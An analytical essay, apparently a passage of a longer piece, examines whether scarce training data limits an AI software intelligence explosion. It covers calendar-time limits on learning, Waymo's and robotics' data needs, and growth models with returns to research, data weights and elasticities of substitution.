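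A company may also refuse to share records that set it apart from competitors, because an AI trained on them could give that advantage away. Davidson expects AI companies to pay more than the records earn their owners, or to train a separate model that only the owner can use. In a footnote, Forethought gives an example of how bargaining could still fail. Three firms each earn $1 a year. If all three share their data, the industry earns $9, but if only two do, it earns $5 and the third firm captures $4 of that. Each firm then has a reason to hold out, because an equal share of the $9 would be only $3. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is, and thinks competition would make refusal hard to sustain. He guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

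Compute contributes little to real-world interaction or to collecting data that do not yet exist. Money and a better learner could meet most of the need, but the pace depends on people agreeing to take part.

### What calendar time adds

Other data can't arrive sooner however much a company pays. A rough lower limit on the time it takes to learn a task from experience is

T ≥ max(H/N, s × d)

- H is the amount of experience the learner needs, in hours.
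- N is the number of people, cars or robots gathering it at once.
- s is the number of rounds that must follow one another, because each builds on the results of the last.
- d is how long one round takes to produce a result.

Suppose a learner needs 10,000 hours of experience in selling industrial equipment. 1,000 salespeople could provide those hours in little more than a working day. But if each sale takes six months and the learner needs five rounds of trying and adjusting, it will need at least two and a half years.

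Money increases N, and a better learner reduces H and perhaps s. Neither changes d, unless someone finds an earlier sign of success or an accurate simulator. In Transformer's example, finding out which medicines slow ageing might take 60 years, even with AI. A reliable blood test for ageing could shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to show that it predicts how long people live.

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) contrasts them with AlphaZero and says they took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the one before. In the formula, a developer can't raise N to 100,000 cars while the software might still kill people.

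The comparison in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* needs updating because Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, now offers rides on freeways, which it didn't at the time. It began offering them in California and Arizona after carrying employees, journalists and other guests on freeways for more than a year. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, Waymo tested its cars over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, and made more training examples by varying the behaviour of other vehicles and the conditions in simulation.

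Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 less than two years later, according to Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. The service operates in 15 US cities, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and were adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). By Waymo's own calculation, they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

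The slow loop produced a working system, and expansion sped up once the cars were reliable. This favours Davidson's view that a general method eventually spreads quickly, but it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since most of the two decades went into making the cars reliable.

Even a fleet of this size gathers data on rare events slowly. Suppose new software would cut crashes with injuries by 10%, from 0.67 to 0.60 per million miles. An 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level would require about 2.2 billion miles with each version. At 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would take around 22 years to drive that far with both versions. If the new software halved the crash rate, about 70 million miles with each version would be enough, which the fleet could drive in eight or nine months. Engineers can learn sooner from near misses and simulated crashes, but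 the value of that evidence depends on how well it predicts real injuries.

A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, according to Transformer. At 30 miles an hour that is 600 miles, or about 1/450,000 of the distance Waymo's cars have driven. The ratio is weaker evidence about learning efficiency than it seems, because most of Waymo's miles were paid work by cars that could already drive, and the teenager had already spent some 16 years learning how objects and people move.

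### How robots learn from people and simulators

Robotics experiments measure more directly how far recordings of people can replace experience on a machine. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-control model on up to 20,854 hours of video from cameras that people wore while working with their hands. Software estimated how their wrists and fingers moved, and the model learned to predict those movements. Its prediction error fell by about the same amount each time the hours of video doubled, and performance on a real robot improved with each increase in training video from 1,000 hours to 20,000.

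The relationship is regular, but each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the amount of data. The increase from 1,000 to 20,000 hours was twentyfold, so another such improvement would take 400,000 hours. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a project called Dyna-2 that has already passed that amount, using one million hours of human video, and still saw gains.

After this general training, Zheng and colleagues added 50 hours of data from people and just 4 hours from a robot doing similar tabletop tasks. The robot could then learn to fold shirts from a single demonstration, with success rates of up to 88%. This is close to the pattern Davidson expects, in which a large general investment means each new skill needs little further investment. But the shared tasks had already included folding, so folding shirts was similar to what the robot had practised.

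*Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far human recordings could replace robot demonstrations in folding cloth. With 100 robot demonstrations and 500 human ones, the robot succeeded 80% of the time in familiar conditions. With only 20 robot demonstrations, the same 500 human ones weren't enough. Sun and colleagues then trained the model broadly on human video of many other tasks, along with about 90 hours of robot data. After that, the same 20 robot demonstrations and 500 human ones gave 80% success. The exchange rate between human and robot data therefore depends on the model's earlier training.

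Adding hours of video and adding kinds of task also had different effects. On a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, going from 1,000 to 4,000 hours of video on the same 500 tasks raised the generalisation score from 5.0 to 7.8. Going from 500 to 6,000 tasks, with 12,000 hours in total, raised it only to 7.0, and scores for precise movements fell. A forecast based only on hours would have wrongly ranked the 12,000-hour dataset above the 4,000-hour one for generalisation.

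Recording people can work better than operating a robot by remote control, the usual way to collect demonstrations. On a bread-serving task, *HumanEgo* (2026) reached 95% success with 30 minutes of human video and 65% with 30 minutes of remote control, using the same learning method. The human recordings had smoother movements, less idle time and more variety.

Simulators could let developers use compute instead of people, and already do for some tasks. *Zero-HLM* (2026) fine-tuned an existing model to control a humanoid robot on three tasks and tested it in the real world.

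| Demonstrations per task | Average real-world success |
|---|---|
| 100 simulated | 43.3% |
| 100 real | 46.7% |
| 800 simulated | 66.7% |

If success rose evenly with each doubling, about 135 simulated demonstrations would match 100 real ones. That rate is favourable because simulated demonstrations can be produced much faster. *High-Fidelity Simulated Data Generation for Real-World Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation Learning* (2025) reports that one graphics card generated over 10,000 demonstrations a day, while a person could collect around 1,000. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), a model trained on simulated data clearly outperformed one with the same architecture trained on real demonstrations, across 120 real-world trials each.

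Other projects had lower success rates on real robots. In *UniBYD* (2025), success rates were above 95% in simulation but averaged 62% on the real robot. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reached only 35% with about 800 simulated demonstrations per task. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best simulation-trained model averaged 25% on a real arm. It put a banana on a plate in 40% of attempts but hung a mug on a rack in only 10%. *AffordSim* attributes the low scores to task difficulty because the models ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real arm.

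These robots mostly picked up, moved and placed objects. The laws of motion are the same in every kitchen, so engineers can use what they already know to build simulators that give robots useful practice. When a simulator isn't accurate enough, robots have to do the rest of their practice physically, in real time. *Import AI 463* (Clark, 2026) describes NVIDIA's ENPIRE, software that runs autonomous experiments on physical robots, like those AI agents already run on computers. ENPIRE could replace the people supervising experiments, but a robot that needs a minute for each attempt can still make at most 1,440 attempts a day.

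### Choices people haven't made

No laws like those of motion predict what customers, voters or opponents will do. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. The answer depends partly on how the other side responds, and it may change as soon as the drones arrive. He compares an AI acting outside the data centre to himself playing the board game Twilight Imperium. He spends weeks planning, and other players' decisions usually ruin the plan within minutes.

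Compute can still help here. Past purchases and votes reveal a lot about future ones, and a model that predicts people well reduces the number of trials needed to learn the rest. Reed's claim is strongest where people face something new, since they may not know their preferences until they try it.

People who do these jobs face the same uncertainty. A founder has no data on how customers will react to a product that doesn't exist, and a general has no record of the next battle. An AI system could therefore replace them without such data if it learned from events as quickly as they do. The lack of data is a bigger obstacle to doing the jobs much better than people do. A system that had never dealt with customers couldn't become a far better judge of them just by thinking longer.

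To get data that do not yet exist, an AI system would have to act and see what happened, and Reed expects AI companies to move in this direction. They might take over whole lines of business to get the data, or build factories and hire workers who wear cameras. He also cites Herbie Bradley's point that the work may change as companies adopt AI, which would make data collected earlier less useful.

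Society may limit how fast such learning happens. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that new knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people or organisations. They think societies probably won't allow AI developers to expand such experiments rapidly, and shouldn't. An online shop can test two versions of a page on a million visitors in a day because a bad page does little harm, but a government comparing two pension systems can't run thousands of trials at once, and the results may take a generation to appear.

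## What separate inputs do to models of self-improving AI

AI research depends less on slow trials of this kind because most of its experiments run on computers. A company might automate AI research, and set off a software intelligence explosion, without knowing much about pensions or customers. But it would still need data to train its automated researchers. How much this need matters depends on whether AI can improve data as readily as algorithms, and most models of the feedback loop don't separate the two.

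### The growth equation

The standard equation comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is

growth rate of S = c × E^λ × S^(−β)

- S is the level of software. Doubling it has the same effect as running the old software on twice as many chips.
- E is research effort, and c is a constant.
- λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate one another's work.
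- β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

A company that doubles its software efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. Once AI does all the research, E is therefore proportional to S, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is called the returns to software R&D.

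Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The example starts with one researcher, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (an r of about 0.63), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (an r of about 1.7), the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, physical limits would slow progress before then.

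A feedback loop that slows down can still produce fast progress for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### Splitting software into algorithms and data

Suppose that software has two parts, algorithms (A) and data (D), which combine like this:

S = A^(1−θ) × D^θ

The weight on data, θ, is between 0 and 1. D measures the quality and coverage of the data, not the quantity. As Davidson points out in his Forethought essay, software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so the loop doesn't need a growing supply of tokens.

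Algorithms improve through research, as before:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

If nobody improves the data, S rises only in proportion to A^(1−θ). The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^((1−θ)λ − β), so growth accelerates only if (1−θ)r is above 1. With r = 1.5 and θ = 0.5, (1−θ)r is 0.75, so growth that would otherwise have accelerated slows.

If the data improve at a steady rate, g_D, progress in algorithms settles where the growing number of AI researchers just offsets the growing difficulty of the work. At that point, A grows r times as fast as S. The growth rate of S is also (1−θ) times that of A plus θ times that of D, which gives

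g_S = θ × g_D / (1 − (1−θ)r)

With the same numbers, this is 0.5 × g_D / 0.25, or twice g_D, so the people who improve the data determine the pace of progress.

If AI improves data as readily as algorithms, D follows the same equation as A. The two then rise together, and the threshold is again r > 1.

| What happens to the data | What happens to software, with r = 1.5 and θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| AI improves them as readily as algorithms | Each doubling takes 21% less time than the last |
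| They improve by 20% a year | Growth settles at about 40% a year |
| They stay the same | Each doubling takes 26% more time than the last |

The doubling times assume that λ is 1. The values of r and θ are an illustration, not an estimate.

In an intermediate case, AI can improve data, but less easily than it can improve algorithms. If r_A and r_D are the returns to research on algorithms and data, the loop accelerates when the weighted average (1−θ)r_A + θr_D is above 1. With r_A = 1.5 and θ = 0.5, r_D only has to be above 0.5. At that value, doubling all the work ever done on data would make the data 41% better. The loop can therefore accelerate even if data is a good deal harder to improve than algorithms, as long as AI can do the work.

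### What past estimates of r contain

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Eth and Davidson cite estimates from Epoch AI that measure effort by the number of researchers. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning.

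Eth and Davidson then adjust for improvements that these figures leave out, such as better fine-tuning and new capabilities, and arrive at roughly 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for experiments, which AI researchers on fixed hardware would not have. The final range is largely a judgement, and it includes both values at which the feedback loop would fade and values at which it would accelerate.

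Anson Ho argues in his Epoch AI review that such estimates assume software progress of only 3× a year. He says his own best guess of 10× would raise r several-fold. Since r is a ratio of growth rates, this change alone would multiply it by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. But the 10× figure covers all stages of training, including those in which developers rely heavily on environments and expert demonstrations, so part of the increase in r may come from data.

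Eth and Davidson also count techniques for obtaining better data as software, so their r may already include gains from data. Suppose software efficiency and the number of researchers both triple every year, which gives an r of 1. If half of the progress, measured in logarithms, came from data made by outside experts, the researchers improved software by a factor of only √3, or about 1.73, a year. Their contribution alone gives an r of 0.5, while the r of 1 also includes the experts' work.

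It would be a mistake to subtract every gain from data, though. If a company's own researchers improved the data by writing better filters, their work is already part of research effort, and AI researchers could take it over. What matters is how much of past progress would continue after automation. For the loop to accelerate, that share has to be above 1/r:

| r, estimated from past progress | Share of progress that must continue |
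|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 33% |

In Patel and Han's small experiment, better corpora accounted for about two-thirds of the gains on a log scale. If that kind of progress stopped, r would have to be above 3. But most of those corpora were selected from existing web pages, and selection is one of the easier kinds of data work to automate.

### When better algorithms can't make up for missing data

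So far, better algorithms could always compensate for poor data, if they were good enough. They may not be able to. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the formula used so far. A more general version is

S = ((1−θ)A^ρ + θD^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity is 1/(1−ρ). If it is below 1, the scarce input increasingly limits the result. The table shows how much software improves when the data stay the same, with θ = 0.5 and both inputs starting at 1.

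| Elasticity of substitution | Algorithms 2 times better | Algorithms 100 times better | Unlimited improvement in algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41× | 10× | no limit |
| 0.83 | 1.40× | 6.0× | 32× |
| 0.71 | 1.38× | 3.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 2.0× | 2× |

With an elasticity of 0.83, software can never become more than 32 times better than at the start, however high r is. The loop might still accelerate for a while before it approaches that limit.

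Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an example with an elasticity of 0.5, in which training requires two processes and total compute is the sum of what each uses. If each uses half of the compute and AI reduces the amount one of them needs to almost zero, overall efficiency only doubles. They call the result a growth spurt, because progress is fast until the other process uses nearly all of the compute.

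There are no good estimates of the elasticity between algorithms and data. The closest debate is about the elasticity between research labour and compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same formula, but applies it to the speed of progress instead of the level of software. With an elasticity of 0.83 and fixed compute, an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make progress at most 32 times faster than today. With 0.7, an estimate for labour and machinery in American manufacturing, the limit is about 6 times.

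Davidson, who wrote the Forethought analysis, thinks the elasticity in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. Several of his reasons bear on data too:

- Economists usually estimate the elasticity in settings where the ratio of labour to machinery varies about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change the ratio by many orders of magnitude, so those estimates are a poor guide. This applies equally to data.
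- As algorithms become more efficient, a company can run more experiments on the same chips. Similarly, a learner that needs fewer examples gets more out of the same archive.
- There are several ways to improve AI, and only one of them has to work. A company short of expert demonstrations might turn to tasks that a program can grade, but this won't help with skills that no available task teaches.

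He also mentions an extreme case, which he thinks came from Ryan Greenblatt. With enough AI researchers, a company could replace its chips by having the researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This would be hopelessly impractical, but it shows that labour can in principle replace any amount of compute. Labour can't replace every kind of data, because nobody can work out by arithmetic how a particular factory machine behaves if its behaviour was never recorded. Missing facts are less of an obstacle in AI research, since a researcher can usually run an experiment to find them.

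### Slower steps or lower returns

Davidson uses Herbie Bradley's division of data into quantity, quality and coverage, but the two disagree about which part of the growth equation a shortage of data would change. Davidson thinks it would mainly lower the constant c, which makes every step slower. Bradley holds that the need for data lowers r, in which case the loop might not accelerate at all.

Davidson expects one slowdown when data quality passes the human-quality ceiling and another, which he calls the paradigm tax, from the lack of human writing about techniques that AI invents.

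His starting point for the paradigm tax is "AI-human parity", when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He expects the AI systems of that time to be faster and far more numerous than the people but to need much more data to learn something new. They would understand the Transformer, for example, because they had trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs about it. If they then invented its replacement, the next generation would have only a handful of papers to learn it from, which wouldn't be enough. The new AI systems could therefore be worse than human researchers at using their predecessors' inventions.

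AI companies could respond by generating a large and varied set of examples of the new technique, or by developing models that learn from fewer examples. Both take time and compute. Companies could also avoid promising techniques that are too hard to teach, but that would slow progress too. These delays disappear once AI learns as efficiently as people do.

Davidson argues that neither slowdown prevents acceleration, because each makes every later step harder by about the same factor. With r = 1.5 and a first doubling that takes one month, the next three take about 0.79, 0.63 and 0.5 months. If every step takes 50% longer, the four doublings take 1.5, 1.19, 0.94 and 0.75 months. Each doubling is slower, but the times still shrink by the same proportion. He would be surprised if data made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

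The handicap doesn't have to be exactly constant for this to work. With r = 1.5, acceleration continues as long as the handicap grows by less than 26% with each doubling of software, but with r = 1.1, growth of about 7% is enough to stop it. A handicap that grows at a fixed rate has the same effect as a lower r, so the two positions differ over whether the handicap grows and how fast.

A more serious difficulty is that some data take a fixed time to make. Suppose every doubling requires a week of work that AI can't speed up, such as collecting judgements from human experts. That week hardly matters when a doubling takes two months, but once the rest of the work takes only three days, the week accounts for most of the time, and no doubling can take less than a week. Davidson's argument holds only if the time spent making data shrinks along with the time spent on the rest of the work.

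This is plausible for text that a model writes. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can produce twice as many examples in a day, unless the examples also have to be longer or need more checking. Eth and Davidson give a similar answer to the objection that training runs take months. If algorithms become 30 times more efficient, a company can use part of the gain to cut training time to a third and the rest to train a model with 10 times more effective compute. Collecting data that depend on people or real-world events doesn't speed up in this way.

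Bradley's position also requires that, in AI research in particular, the returns to work on data are much lower than those to work on algorithms, or that a large part of the data comes from people whose output AI can't increase. With r_A = 1.5 and equal weights, the loop fades only if r_D is below 0.5. It isn't enough for data to be expensive or for each improvement to be harder than the last, which is true of algorithms too.

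A very low r_D is less likely for AI research than for most other jobs, because AI companies can study their own models at work. But r_D could still be very low, because the value of a research direction may only become clear after months of further work, and such judgements are hard to turn into training data.

The need to collect data could also delay the start of the loop. Davidson thinks this is plausible because skills from reinforcement learning still seem to transfer poorly. Companies might have to record their researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of AI research before they can automate it. Such a delay would change when E becomes proportional to S in the growth equation, but it would not change r.

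### Gains that need more compute, and gains that don't

If much of past progress came from data, the self-improvement loop might be stronger than it looks, because some data work is well suited to automation. One example is the search for better training text that Greenblatt described. Ho suggests in the Epoch AI review that better RL environments alone might be enough for a software intelligence explosion, but he doesn't know how far this could go.

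Ho's suggestion is a response to the fact that many of the largest gains from algorithms depend on scale. Existing models of the loop credit these gains to research effort instead of growing compute, and he thinks they overstate r as a result. On fixed hardware, AI researchers would have to find improvements that work well without more compute. Ho suspects that these are hard to find, because human researchers would probably have found easy ones already. Better data might avoid the problem, although its gains could also depend on scale.

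Davidson accepts the point about scale-dependent gains. He says that if algorithmic progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute, the estimate of r should also be halved, which could easily prevent a software intelligence explosion. He classifies this as a compute bottleneck, not a data bottleneck, but the same arithmetic applies to data made by people. If half of past progress depended on a growing supply of expert work, and that supply stopped growing, r would be halved. However, AI may be able to take over the experts' work, whereas hardware stays fixed by definition in a software intelligence explosion.

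Cunningham and colleagues show how strict the limit from compute could be with an extreme example:

C = min(A, T) × T

In one model of self-improving AI, capability (C) depends on the quality of algorithms (A) and training compute (T). Better algorithms raise C until A reaches T, after which C stays at T² until T increases. One reason to doubt that real algorithms are this limited is that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to grow. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

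Similarly, developers who can buy demonstrations have less reason to work on algorithms that learn from few examples, so past progress may understate what researchers could achieve if data were scarce. This argument about incentives doesn't establish that such algorithms exist.

Ho's and Davidson's estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Ho leans against a dramatic acceleration, but gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. In the earlier Forethought analysis, Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow that much within a year without more hardware, despite limits on compute. Neither estimate comes from a calculation, and Davidson's predates his essay on data.

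### What current formal models include

None of the main models has a separate equation for AI research on data. Davidson and Houlden treat everything except compute as software. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms, which in effect means that AI can improve data as readily as algorithms. D therefore rises with A, and the threshold stays at r above 1.

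*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, goes further. Cunningham and colleagues treat data as an input to capability alongside algorithms and training compute. Capability then feeds back into research on algorithms. They measure each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, and multiply the elasticities around the loop. Capabilities accelerate without any growth in outside inputs if

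(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

In the version of the model with bottlenecks, the supply of data is fixed. The condition for acceleration looks the same, but a shortage of data can make capability respond less to improvements in algorithms as the loop proceeds, so an acceleration may start and then fade.

They estimate two of the three terms. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return to research of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks that rises about 15 points when training compute increases tenfold. This gives 6.5 for the last term, assuming that better algorithms affect the score in the same way as more compute. For the product to be above 1, each additional point has to increase research effort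 by at least 15%.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold increase, which works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, so the true figure would be further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the value of an additional point to be rising.

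The calibration doesn't separate the effect of data from that of compute. The 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, but developers often also give larger models more or better data. If half of the gain came from data, and data stopped improving, the last term would fall to 3.25, and each point would have to increase research effort by about 31%. The estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year could also include gains from data.

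In another version of the model, more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for compute and generates data, and both make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more output brings 1% more new data. Output can mean a whole economy's GDP or one company's revenue, so the model also covers an AI company that spends its growing revenue on expert demonstrations. They expect these economic loops to be slower than the loop through research.

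In this version, AI can increase the supply of data only by raising output, so an AI researcher who builds a better environment has no direct effect on the data. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help design environments, and they list a model with separate research sectors for software, hardware and data as future work. Such a model would need a value for r_D.

They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones if better algorithms are enough for AI to surpass people at optimising AI systems, but other work needs data that the AI lacks. Reed could then be right about most jobs even if a software intelligence explosion takes place, unless the explosion also produces the data-efficient learner that Davidson expects.

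*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one development cycle to the next. The model implies that AI can progress quickly without passing the threshold, and can pass it before anyone notices an acceleration. For example, a company that doubles its spending on expert data every year might improve its models rapidly even though the models contribute little to the improvement.

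In a note for METR (2026) on the implications of the Cunningham paper, two of the nine economists and researchers who wrote the paper list data among the bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, along with compute, experiments and skills too specific to AI research. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How to measure the weight of data

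Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish what they spend on data, because almost no estimates exist. If a company divides its budget to get the most capability for its money, the share it spends on an input indicates how much a small percentage increase in that input would improve its models. For example, if it spends $1 on data for every $8 on training compute, 1% more data should improve its models about an eighth as much as 1% more compute.

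A low share of spending on data wouldn't prove that data are unimportant, because a cheap input can still be essential. The share also leaves out the time the company's own researchers spend on data. Changes in the share could be more informative, because if the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the share should rise as data become scarce relative to the other inputs.

The paper also calls existing estimates of how well compute can replace research labour inconclusive, and proposes ways to measure this. A company could give teams random amounts of compute and labour and compare their progress. The experiment would cost less with AI labour, and it would cost even less to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Companies could ask the same questions about data.

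However, doubling one input reveals little about how well inputs substitute for each other. With data fixed and θ = 0.5, algorithms that are twice as good improve software by 41% if the elasticity of substitution is 1 and by 40% if it is 0.83. No survey of managers could detect that difference, although better algorithms can improve software without limit in the first case and by at most 32 times in the second. If algorithms are 100 times better, software is 10 times better in the first case and 6 times better in the second, and an experiment might detect that difference.

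Patel and Han's comparison of recipes and corpora comes closest to measuring θ, but it covers only small models and corpora that people had already made. A more direct test would give three groups of AI researchers equal compute. The first would work with a fixed collection of text and tasks, the second could use AI to improve the collection, and the third could also hire human experts. The gap between the first two groups would measure what AI gains by working on data, and the gap between the last two would measure what human experts still add. The test would have to run for several generations of models to show whether either gap is growing.
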